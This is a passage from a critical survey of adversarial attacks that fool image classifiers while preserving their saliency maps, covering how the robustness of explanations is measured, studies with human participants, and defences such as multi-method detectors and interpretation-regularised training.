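The group had used the same design on convolutional networks three years earlier. *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues, 2022) briefly describes a query-based version of AdvEdge. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes it more fully and names it QuScore. The journal version is *Stealthy Query-Efficient OpaqueAttack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (2025).

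With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169 as the source, QuScore fooled other convolutional networks on 95% to 100% of ImageNet photographs. The median number of queries was five in every test, but a minority of difficult images raised the averages to between 158 and 480. Five is also the number of starting images, each of which takes one query to check, so for at least half of the photographs the perturbation transferred without any search. Tests in the 2022 paper that used the same network as source and target support this, with averages of 5.00 queries in three cases and 8.66 in the fourth.

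On ImageNet, the average confidence in the wrong class was also only between 0.41 and 0.55, which Abdukhamidov and colleagues list as a limitation. A system that rejects low-confidence predictions would stop many of these images without checking their saliency maps.

QuScore's reported IoU scores are suspiciously high. The median for Grad was above 0.9, higher and steadier than for CAM, whose scores varied on VGG-19 and Inception-v3. But Grad was the hardest method to imitate in the ADV² attacks, which had full access to the model. An attacker with less access should not get a closer match, so the higher scores more likely come from how IoU was measured than from a better attack. QuScore's IoU is averaged over nine thresholds for what counts as highlighted, while the ADV² figures used a different procedure.

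The query-based version may also lose the feature that gave AdvEdge its name. In the 2022 paper, the starting perturbation $\delta$ keeps only the direction of each change that AdvEdge made:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} -\varepsilon & x' - x < 0 \\ \;\;\,\varepsilon & x' - x \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is a value in the benign image and $x'$ the same value after AdvEdge. Every value moves by the full budget, including those that AdvEdge left alone because they lay in a smooth area. The noise is then no longer concentrated on the edges. This fits the noise rates, which are 0.20 or 0.21 in every ImageNet test.

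Images that QuScore produced for one target also fooled a third network 69% of the time on average, with individual rates from 48% to 85% across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### When the classifier returns only a label

Many classifiers don't reveal probabilities. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) drew attention to attacks that use only the final decision, and showed that one could compete with the best gradient-based attacks at changing the prediction. In *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to joint attacks with a method called DBAA. It tries to keep the map close to the benign one while making the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, which is harder than the goal of AdViT or QuScore. Zhan and colleagues report high success rates and IoU scores for every combination of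 classifier and explanation method they tested. According to the AdViT paper, those tests covered only convolutional networks and maps of the CAM and Grad-CAM type. These maps are coarse, so they are probably the easiest to preserve with so little information.

Terms like "black-box" need care in this literature. The attack on CLIP's maps in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* is labelled "grey-box" because the attacker doesn't alter the model or know its training data. But the attacker does use the model's gradients, which are most of what white-box access provides.

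### One perturbation for a whole class

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) introduces SingleADV, an attack designed to use a single perturbation for every image of one class. For example, it is meant to make a classifier label all dogs as geese without changing how it labels tractors or wolves, and to leave the saliency maps as they were.

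They tried three such changes (panda to cat, dog to goose and cup to wolf) on four convolutional networks, with CAM, Grad and MASK. On photographs the attack had not used, the perturbation succeeded 74% of the time on average, with a confidence of 0.78. Inception-v3 was the most resistant network, with average success rates of 63% to 68%. The IoU between the attacked images' maps and the benign maps was above 0.6 for CAM and Grad, and much lower for MASK. These results are weaker than those of ADV², as expected, since a fixed pattern can't adapt to the object's position or outline.

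SingleADV was much less selective than its name suggests. About 33% of images from other classes also received a wrong label. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call this a limited impact and compare it with 41.5% for an earlier attack, but anyone who monitored the classifier's accuracy would soon notice that a third of its other answers were wrong. The formal objective is also lenient on this point. It requires the attack to send other images $s$ to the target class $y_t$ with a probability below a threshold,

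$$P\big(f(s + p) = y_t\big) < \gamma$$

where $p$ is the perturbation and $\gamma$ is the same threshold that the attacked class must reach. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the condition would allow 79% of all other images to become geese. It places no limit at all on other kinds of error.

An attacker without access to the target's parameters can train a substitute network to imitate the target's outputs, then use the substitute to compute the perturbation. In a test on 30 images against a real scene-recognition model, perturbations from two substitutes had success rates of roughly 30% and 50%. The same perturbations fooled the substitutes themselves more than 60% and 70% of the time. With so few images, each rate could be off by more than 15 percentage points.

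The scene-recognition model provided no saliency maps, so nobody could check whether the attack preserved them. In a controlled test with ResNet-50 as the target and VGG-16 as the substitute, the success rate and the IoU were both around 60%. Abdukhamidov and colleagues infer from this that the real model's maps would have stayed similar. The inference is weak because the perturbation transferred less well to the real model than to ResNet-50, and its effect on the map may also have differed.

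## How the robustness of explanation methods is measured

A robust saliency map should stay roughly the same when a small change to an image doesn't change the prediction. But if the change flips the prediction, a map that stays the same hides the attack. Many tests measure only how much the map changes, so a method that is easy to exploit can get the best score. Even a method that returned the same map for every image, and so explained nothing, would get a perfect score on these tests.

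Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, which is sensible as long as the classifier treats the inputs alike. Gu and Tresp (2019) objected in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that a tiny change to an input can lead a network to a completely different decision, and that the saliency map should then change too. There are exceptions, such as the earlier example of two dog breeds, where one map can suit both labels.

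### Scoring the two failures separately

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, gave each failure its own definition. Let $x$ be the benign image, $y$ its predicted class and $x'$ an altered image within the budget. They define

$$J = \max_{i \neq y}\big(f_i(x') - f_y(x')\big)$$

This is the lead of the strongest other class on the altered image. It is negative while the prediction holds and reaches zero when the prediction changes. With $D$ for the difference between the two maps, the failures are

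$$\hat F = \{D > \beta \text{ and } J < 0\}, \qquad \tilde F = \{D < \alpha \text{ and } J \ge 0\}$$

Images in $\hat F$ keep their class but get a clearly different map. Images in $\tilde F$ change class but keep nearly the same map, which is the goal of a map-preserving attack. Huang and colleagues mostly set $D$ to 1 divided by the Pearson correlation of the maps. They count maps as different if the correlation is below 0.4 and as the same if it is above 0.6, and leave values in between unclassified.

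Taken literally, this choice of $D$ treats some nearly opposite maps as the same. A correlation of −0.9 means that the new map is close to a photographic negative of the old one, but $1/(-0.9)$ is about −1.1, well below the threshold $\alpha = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. Taking the absolute value doesn't help, because 1.1 is also below $\alpha$.

A genetic algorithm searches for the worst case using only the outputs of the classifier and the explanation method. It looks for the largest $D$ among images that keep their class and the smallest $D$ among images that lose it. With a radius of 0.03, it found severe cases of both failures in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The maps of same-class images had an average correlation of 0.02 with the originals, while those of misclassified images had a correlation of 0.85.

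Testing with random noise can miss most of the worst-case change in a saliency map, so a method can pass many such tests and still be easy to attack. With half a million samples each on CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm found an average worst-case squared change in the map of 42.4, while random sampling found 0.6. Huang and colleagues also estimated how often a random change within the radius would produce each failure. These failures are too rare to count directly, so they broke each one into a chain of more likely steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. For the CIFAR-10 network, the probability that a random change would land in $\tilde F$ was about $10^{-31}$.

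Huang and colleagues then compared explanation methods on 100 handwritten digits. The maps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores each input against a reference image, were the hardest to change when the class stayed the same, but they had no such advantage when the class changed. The researchers suggest that averaging over a path from the reference image keeps the map stable in both cases, even though it should change when the class does.

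### What the common measures miss

Attack success rate usually covers only the prediction, and papers report the similarity of the maps as a separate average. An average IoU of 0.65 could mean that every image scored 0.65, or that half scored 1.0 and half 0.3. With the usual threshold of 0.5, every map passes in the first case and only half pass in the second. A joint success rate, the share of images that get the wrong class and also pass the map test, would distinguish these cases.

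Confidence is hard to compare between networks. Doubling all of a network's class scores doesn't change its predictions, but if there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, it raises the predicted class's probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

Map distance depends on how much of the image the map highlights. Suppose a map marks 5% of the pixels 1 and the rest 0. If the marked region moves elsewhere with no overlap, the distance is only 0.10. If the map goes blank, the distance is 0.05, the same as if only half the region had moved. Pesce and colleagues divide the total change by the sum of the original map's values. This makes sparse and dense maps easier to compare, since the moved region now scores 200%, but a blank map still scores lower, at 100%.

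For IoU, take two highlighted areas of 100 pixels that share 67. Together they cover 133 pixels, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{67}{133} \approx 0.504$$

A saliency map that highlights 100 pixels still passes if 33 of them move, though an inspector might well notice if those 33 covered the dog's face. The map also passes, with a score of 0.503, if the highlighted area grows to 199 pixels and still includes the original 100.

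Rank correlation ignores the values and compares only the order of the pixels. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the two usual versions, Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - \tilde R_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Here $R_i$ and $\tilde R_i$ are the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, and $d$ is the number of pixels. The two maps rank $n_+$ pairs of pixels in the same order and $n_-$ pairs in opposite orders. If four regions ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 become 2, 1, 4, 3, then $\rho = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.33$, because local swaps lower Kendall's $\tau$ more than $\rho$.

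Both versions give black pixels the same weight as bright ones. If the brightest tenth of a map keeps its exact order and the other nine tenths, all nearly black, are shuffled at random, the maps look the same but $\rho$ is only about 0.27. The result also depends on how signs are treated. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses Spearman's correlation both with and without absolute values. If every score switches sign, the correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 without them.

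Top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that two maps have in common, excludes the dark background but is very sensitive to position. If a map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to zero.

Cosine similarity depends on the pattern of a map and not its overall strength, which suits maps that software will rescale for display anyway. But any rescaling is a choice about what to compare, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes about turning each map into a probability distribution. That paper compares saliency maps with records of where people look, and its procedure drops all evidence against a class because gaze records have no negative values.

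With any of these measures, researchers must still choose which class's map to compare. Boopathy and colleagues built one attack to preserve only the true class's map. In the example they show, the attack left the wrong class's map less correlated with its original than plain PGD did.

### Baselines

Some of these measures give unrelated maps a respectable score:

| Measure | Identical maps | Unrelated maps |
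|---|---|---|
| Map distance | 0 | 0.33, if the values are random between 0 and 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.05 if each map highlights a random 10% of the image, 0.33 at 50%, 0.50 at 67% |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 1 | 0 |
| Top-1,000 overlap, 224 by 224 pixels | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 if signs are random, 0.75 if the values are random between 0 and 1 |

Real maps probably overlap more than random ones because photographers tend to put the subject near the centre. The map of an unrelated photograph, processed in the same way, is therefore a better reference than a random map. An IoU of 0.55 is impressive if unrelated photographs average 0.15, but not if they average 0.50.

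Ordinary PGD shows how far the saliency map moves when the attacker ignores it. If PGD and a joint attack produce maps equally similar to the original, the map term in the joint attack's loss has not helped preserve the map.

The February 2026 tests on time series by Wang and colleagues included PGD, ADV², random noise and their own joint attack, TSEF. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every point in a reference region ranks above every point outside it. These are the results for TimeX++, an explanation method for time series:

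| Attack | Success, synthetic LowVar data | Map score, LowVar | Success, heart recordings | Map score, heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign noise | 1.4% | 0.786 | 9.3% | 0.636 |
| PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| ADV² | 79.5% | 0.617 | 93.5% | 0.705 |
| TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On the synthetic data, PGD severely distorts the map, while TSEF and noise leave it largely intact. A test with noise alone would therefore have made TimeX++ look safe. On the heart recordings, the maps after PGD match the reference region about as well as the maps after harmless noise. By this measure, the explanation did little to reveal the attack there, even though PGD does not target the explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that stable explanations are a "misleading proxy" for robust decisions.

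### Do ordinary attacks show up in the map?

Studies of images disagree on whether adversarial attacks visibly change saliency maps. Gu and Tresp attacked VGG16 on ImageNet with the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and C&W. With every existing saliency method they tried, the maps for the predicted class looked the same before and after the attack. But Zhang and colleagues found that images attacked with PGD were "easily identifiable" from their saliency maps.

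Both findings can be right, because the tests differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues forced the classifier to predict a class chosen at random from a thousand. The sign-based attacks that Gu and Tresp describe only push the image away from its correct class, so it can end up in a similar one. In one of their examples, the prediction changes from a vulture to a kite, another bird of prey, and much the same saliency map could suit both. The perturbations also differ in size, because C&W searches for a small one, while PGD may use its whole budget.

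The explanation methods also matter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PGD disturbed the Grad maps least. Gu and Tresp concentrate on guided backpropagation, a variant of Grad that discards negative gradients at every ReLU and whose maps tend to resemble the input image whatever the class. Gu and Tresp judged the similarity by eye, while Zhang and colleagues also measured it. Running both kinds of attack on the same networks and explanation methods would show which difference matters most.

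Gu and Tresp traced part of the problem to the display. They took photographs with several labelled objects and compared the guided-backpropagation maps for two of the classes. Nearly all the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, but the average score differed by up to 80%. The usual rescaling removes exactly this difference. Their remedy divides each map $s$ by its total, one colour channel at a time, and then subtracts the map of a competing class $m$ from the map of class $k$:

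$$\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\Big)$$

For a photograph of a sheepdog, the new map highlights the head before the attack, and the background and parts of the body afterwards. This shows that a more sensitive map is possible, but Gu and Tresp acknowledge that the test covers only attackers who don't know about the map. The map's formula consists of gradients and simple arithmetic, so a joint attack could include it in the map loss.

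### Comparing only images with similar outputs

A map can change because the explanation method is unstable, or because the network itself now responds differently. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, posted in December 2025, try to measure only the instability of the method. They call an altered image $\tilde x$ similar to $x$ if it lies close to $x$ and the score of the predicted class has barely moved:

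$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps over such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2$$

A lower value is better. They justify the restriction with an example: random noise of at most 0.05 per value made a network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. An ordinary noise test may therefore include many images whose maps ought to change.

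Kiourti and colleagues produce suitable images by training a generative adversarial network for each photograph. One network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. An extra loss controls the class score. Oddly, as printed, it penalises images whose score has dropped by less than $\delta$ but not those with larger drops. With $\delta = 5$, a drop of 1 gives a penalty of 4 and a drop of 6 gives none. This might be a way to stop the generator from producing copies, but the other parts of the loss would then have to limit how far the score drops.

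The test of OSR covered eight explanation methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each dataset. The badly trained networks were trained for only one or two passes through the data, and on CIFAR-10 this gave an accuracy of 56.9%, compared with 83.9% for the well-trained network. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets. An older measure, which compares maps across nearby training images of the same class, sometimes ranked them differently. On CIFAR-10, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

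This consistent ordering is useful, but it may only reflect differences in the scale of the methods' scores. The formula doesn't rescale the maps, so a method whose scores are ten times smaller gets an OSR ten times lower. A method that always returns the same map would get an OSR of zero, the best possible score.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, or how well the scores of a group of pixels predict the drop in the output from removing that group. SmoothGrad came second for robustness on the well-trained MNIST network but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity. Choosing a method for its robustness could therefore mean choosing one that describes the classifier badly.

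OSR does not cover joint attacks, since the procedure keeps only images that retain their class. The formal definition does not guarantee this, because its condition on $F_y$ can hold even when the prediction changes. In the earlier example of a monkey scoring 8 and a fish 3, an attacker could leave the monkey's score unchanged and raise the fish's to 9. The definition therefore needs an added requirement that the class stays the same.

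### When the classifier has stopped working

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, dated May 2026, measure the worst change in a map's direction. They scale each map to length 1 and search for

$$\mathcal{R} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| \frac{g(x)}{\|g(x)\|} - \frac{g(x')}{\|g(x')\|} \right\| - \gamma\,\|l - l'\|$$

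where $x' = x + \delta$, and $l$ and $l'$ are the log-probabilities for the two images. If $\theta$ is the angle between the maps, the first term equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so it is 0 for the same direction and 2 for the opposite one. The second term discourages changes in the output, so the search is mainly for attacks on the explanation alone.

They report this number alongside accuracy, training time and any restrictions on the network's design. The results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, show why accuracy has to be there:

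| Version of the network | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity $\mathcal{R}$, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity $\mathcal{R}$, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation function, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The altered ResNet-50 has the most stable saliency maps of the seven versions tested, but its accuracy is at chance level, which is 10% for ten classes. Ranking the versions by sensitivity alone would have put it first.

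Their way of combining the measures doesn't fully solve the problem. They rank the versions on each measure and add up the ranks, which gives the smoothed version an overall rank of 4 and ordinary training a rank of 5. A network that guesses therefore ranks above one that is right 77% of the time, partly because the smoothed version also did well on the transformer. Requiring a minimum accuracy to enter the comparison would prevent this.

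### What people do with the maps

Saliency maps can help people anticipate a classifier's mistakes. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested 160 people, 40 for each combination of explanations. The participants had to say which of two classes a ResNet-50 had chosen for a photograph. Some of the photographs were "natural adversarial" images, which nobody has altered but which classifiers confidently get wrong. The fitted model in the paper implies these rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

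| Photograph | No explanation | With a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, misclassified | 26% | 49% |
| Ordinary, misclassified | 27% | 44% |
| Ordinary, correctly classified | 97% | 95% |

People without an explanation mostly assumed the classifier was right. The maps made people more suspicious, but their accuracy on the misclassified photographs rose only to about chance. Folke and colleagues think the maps helped by showing the classifier relying on strange features. A map-preserving attack is designed to remove that clue.

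Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used real PGD images along with natural ones. They asked 320 members of the public whether a ResNet-34's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the confidence, and some also saw a heat map or three similar training photographs. The PGD budget was 16/255, because most images from weaker attacks became correctly classified again after conversion to JPEG. A third of the images in the pool were adversarial:

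| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map (similar in principle to MASK) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the most eye-catching object doesn't use the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. On the adversarial dog photographs, people did best when they saw only the classifier's confidence. These results are poor support for the idea that a person inspecting a heat map will catch attacks, even when the attacker hasn't tried to control the map.

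The same study found that IoU and two related scores correlated poorly with how well people performed. Its IoU compares a map with a box that a person drew around the object, while the IoU in ADV² compares two maps, so the finding doesn't directly discredit the ADV² score. But it gives reason to doubt that any overlap score measures what people notice.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) suggests one reason for the mismatch. People were more willing to accept a map that covered too much of the scene than one that covered too little, and they favoured maps with nearly all-or-nothing values. IoU doesn't distinguish between too much and too little coverage. For a 100-pixel object, a 200-pixel highlighted area that contains it and a 50-pixel area inside it both score 0.5.

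The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that saliency maps help people spot biased classifiers but consistently fail to help them understand why a classifier got an image wrong. None of these experiments showed people the results of an attack on both the classifier and its saliency map, so the claim that adversarial images that preserve the map would fool a human inspector is still based on similarity scores and researchers' own impressions.

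### A sound test

A convincing test of an explanation method would combine the precautions that these studies take separately:

1. Give the attacker white-box access, including knowledge of any check on the map. An attack designed around the defence in this way is an adaptive attack. If it fails, try other searches before crediting the method, since random sampling missed most of what a genetic algorithm found.
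2. Attack in both directions and report the results separately. One attack should keep the class and move the map as far as possible, and the other should change the class and keep the map. Some target classes should depend on a different part of the picture, so that the map has a reason to change.
3. Use several budgets, starting near the smallest one that changes the prediction. For each, give the joint success rate and the spread of map scores as well as the average.
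4. Compute the same scores for random noise, ordinary PGD and unrelated photographs, with one fixed rule for signs, scaling and cut-offs.
5. Report accuracy on clean images and exclude classifiers that fall below a stated minimum. Report fidelity too, because a map can be stable and wrong.
6. If the claim is that people would or wouldn't notice, ask people. Show them one image and its map at a time, without the benign copy, in a mixture of clean, PGD and joint-attack images. Count how often they reject the clean ones, since an inspector who distrusts everything would also catch every attack.

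## Defences and how well they hold

Researchers have tried to stop joint attacks by comparing saliency maps from several explanation methods, by retraining the explanation method or the classifier, and by averaging over noisy copies of the image. Most of these defences did well in their own tests, but few of those tests used an attacker who knew about the defence, so the results are hard to trust.

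### Why a defence needs an adaptive test

Suppose a defended classifier still labels 60% of images correctly under PGD. Its accuracy against the best possible attack is then at most 60%, because a better search might find harmful changes that PGD missed. For any attack $A$ that stays within the budget,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x)) = y\big]$$

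The left side is the share of the $n$ test images for which no change within the budget can cause an error. The right side is the share for which attack $A$ causes no error. An adaptive attack usually gives a tighter bound. Likewise, a detector's catch rate on old attacks is weak evidence of its catch rate on new ones.

Anyone who had tested Grad only against the basic version of ADV², without the smooth stand-in for the ReLU gradient, would have wrongly concluded that Grad resists joint attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that an adapted ADV² sharply lowered the rate at which a detector caught adversarial images.

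A defence has "obfuscated gradients" if it merely makes gradients useless to the attacker. Boopathy and colleagues checked their own defence for two symptoms of this: a larger budget doesn't help the attack, and a single large step works better than many small ones. They found neither, which is reassuring, but a defence can pass both checks and still fail against an untried attack.

### Using several explanation methods at once

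Zhang and colleagues suggest using several explanation methods together, because an image built to fool one often produces a suspicious map under another. This defence works only if attacks don't transfer between explanation methods. Zhang and colleagues measured little such transfer, but Abdukhamidov and colleagues report "significantly better transferability" for AdvEdge and AdvEdge+.

The table gives the map distance on ResNet-50 for images built against the method itself, followed by the lowest distance for images built against any of the other three:

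| Method that produces the map | ADV², original | ADV², rerun | AdvEdge+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.081, 0.093 | 0.074, 0.091 |
| CAM | 0.05, 0.17 | 0.063, 0.246 | 0.062, 0.241 |
| MASK | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.545, 0.523 | 0.482, 0.523 |
| RTS | 0.01, 0.13 | 0.098, 0.092 | 0.097, 0.069 |

In the original experiment, even the best transfer left the map at least twice as far from the benign map as a direct attack did. Six of the twelve possible transfers gave a closer match than plain PGD, an attack that ignores the map, while five gave a worse match and one was equal. The transferred images therefore had little advantage over PGD images.

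The AdvEdge results can't support a claim of good transfer. On MASK, the direct ADV² attack did worse than the attack transferred from CAM, and RTS shows the same pattern. If a direct attack doesn't control the map, the experiment can't show that control carries over to another map. The direct attack clearly worked only on CAM, where the distance roughly quadrupled under transfer, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

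AdvEdge+ lowered ten of the twelve transfer distances compared with ADV², but nine of the twelve changed by less than 0.015. The results also have no row for plain PGD.

Even when transfer is low, a person may not notice the attack. Abdukhamidov and colleagues point out that the transferred maps usually still highlight the object, so someone who has never seen the benign map might accept them.

Zhang and colleagues name two unsolved problems with using several explanation methods. The methods disagree even on clean images, so an inspector needs a rule for deciding which disagreements are suspicious. An attacker could also include the maps from all the methods in the loss. Abdukhamidov and colleagues say this requires a lot of computation, but in their timings, separate attacks on the four methods took about four minutes per image in total. The computation required is therefore a weak safeguard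 on its own, although controlling four maps at once within one perturbation budget may well be difficult.

### Detectors that combine the maps

A program can learn which disagreements between saliency maps suggest an attack. Abdukhamidov and colleagues built one in which the image network VGG-16 extracts features from a stack of maps. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many simple decision rules, then labels the stack as benign or adversarial. For each experiment they produced 2,000 benign and 2,000 adversarial samples. They built the adversarial images against one explanation method, then computed the maps of that method and one or two others. In some tests with two methods, they added the product of the two maps as a third layer.

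| Explanation methods | Accuracy, maps alone | Accuracy, with the product added |
|---|---|---|
| Grad, CAM | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| Grad, MASK | 0.869 | 0.911 |
| CAM, MASK | 0.866 | 0.894 |
| Grad, RTS | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| CAM, RTS | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| MASK, RTS | 0.701 | 0.714 |

With maps from Grad, CAM and MASK, the detector reached an accuracy of 0.975, where guessing would score 0.5. When RTS was one of the three methods, accuracy was only 0.838 to 0.861. Adding RTS to Grad and CAM lowered it from 0.896 to 0.861. An extra map can't remove information from the other two, so the drop must come from how the detector learned. Differences of a few points between rows may therefore mean little.

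Even a detector scoring 0.975 would be hard to use where attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector misclassifies 2.5% of adversarial images and 2.5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 images, it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

The attacker in these tests targeted one explanation method and knew nothing about the detector. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could adapt to all the methods, but they did not test such an attack.

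### Training the explanation method

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the explanation method itself more responsive to attacks. Their technique, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), applies to methods that have parameters of their own. They tested it on RTS, the separate network that predicts a map in one pass. If $\theta$ stands for that network's parameters and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the ADV² version of image $x$, the added loss is

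$$\ell_{\mathrm{aid}}(\theta) = -\big\|g(x;\theta) - g(\mathcal{A}(x);\theta)\big\|_1$$

Because of the minus sign, minimising this loss increases the difference between the two maps. Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary RTS loss, which keeps the maps sensible on clean images.

The retrained network gave almost the same maps as ordinary RTS on clean images. ADV² could closely match the benign maps on ordinary RTS, but its maps on the retrained network were easy to tell apart from the benign ones. In another test, the researchers added random noise at two strengths, which made the classifier mislabel 3% and 30% of images. On mislabelled images, the retrained network's maps changed much more than those of ordinary RTS.

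All the noisy samples shown were misclassified. At the weaker noise level, 97% of images were still classified correctly, and a good explanation method should leave their saliency maps unchanged. If the retrained network reacts to any noise, it would raise many false alarms.

The loss also accepts any map that differs from the benign one, whether or not it explains the new prediction. A network could satisfy it by detecting the noise typical of ADV² and producing an unusual map, in which case a different attack might still succeed. AID doesn't change the classifier, so it can't correct the wrong predictions or help Grad or CAM, whose maps come straight from the classifier.

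### Training the classifier

The standard way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which it learns from PGD images with their correct labels. Boopathy and colleagues use perturbed images differently. Their classifier learns its labels from clean images, and a penalty discourages it from changing its maps when someone perturbs the image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta; x, y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \tilde{D}(x, x+\delta)\Big]$$

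Here $\theta$ holds the classifier's parameters, $\ell_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\gamma = 0.01$ sets the weight of the penalty. The map change is

$$\tilde{D}(x,x') = \tfrac12\big\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\big\|_1 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq y} P_i(x')\,\big\|I(x,i)-I(x',i)\big\|_1$$

The first term covers the map of the true class $y$. The second covers the maps of the wrong classes, weighted by the probability $P_i$ that the classifier assigns to each class on the perturbed image. If an attack makes "fish" the leading class, the fish map gets most of the weight.

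The two-class bound explains why this should protect the prediction. To succeed, an attack must change the two maps by an average of at least half the clean margin. If the margin is 5 and no perturbation within the budget can change the maps by more than 2 on average, no attack can succeed. The classifier could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its class scores, since CAM maps shrink with them, but the margin would shrink too. The ordinary loss discourages this by rewarding a clear lead for the right class.

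The method comes in two versions. Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, as in the formula. Int2 searches for the one that most increases the classification loss, then penalises the map change it causes. On CIFAR-10, with 200-step PGD, the share of correct predictions was:

| Training | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
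| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Int, true class's map only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

At 8/255, penalising only the true class's map was hardly better than no defence, which is good evidence for including the wrong classes. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing because the 17% baseline is weak. Mądry and colleagues reported about 46% for their own network at 8/255. The tests also used only 200 images, which leaves each figure uncertain by several percentage points.

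On Restricted ImageNet, Int classified 28% of attacked images correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 7% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 66%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. Both defences were trained against perturbations of up to 0.003, which is less than one brightness level and about a tenth of the size used in the test. The result suggests that the map penalty works better against attacks much stronger than those used in training, but it doesn't show which method would be more accurate if both were trained at 8/255.

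The MNIST results support this reading. At the training budget of 0.3, adversarial training scored 89%, Int2 84.5% and Int 79%. At 0.4, adversarial training fell to 0%, Int2 to 38.5% and Int to 14%.

Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar penalty based on integrated gradients. In Boopathy and colleagues' MNIST tests, training with this penalty alone gave only 0.5% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.3, and combining it with adversarial training gave 88%. Each training pass also took at least four times as long as with Int.

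The defences also made the maps more stable. Boopathy and colleagues tested this with a separate attack that tried to change the true class's CAM map as much as possible. On Restricted ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.67 after ordinary training, 0.88 after adversarial training and 0.95 after Int or Int2. Adversarial training alone brought most of the improvement.

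Abdukhamidov and colleagues repeated this kind of training on CIFAR-10 with similar results. At 8/255, the trained classifier got 28.0% of images right, compared with 8.5% for an undefended one. The rank correlation of the CAM maps was about 0.70 for the trained classifier and −0.10 for the undefended one. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.5% to 68.5%.

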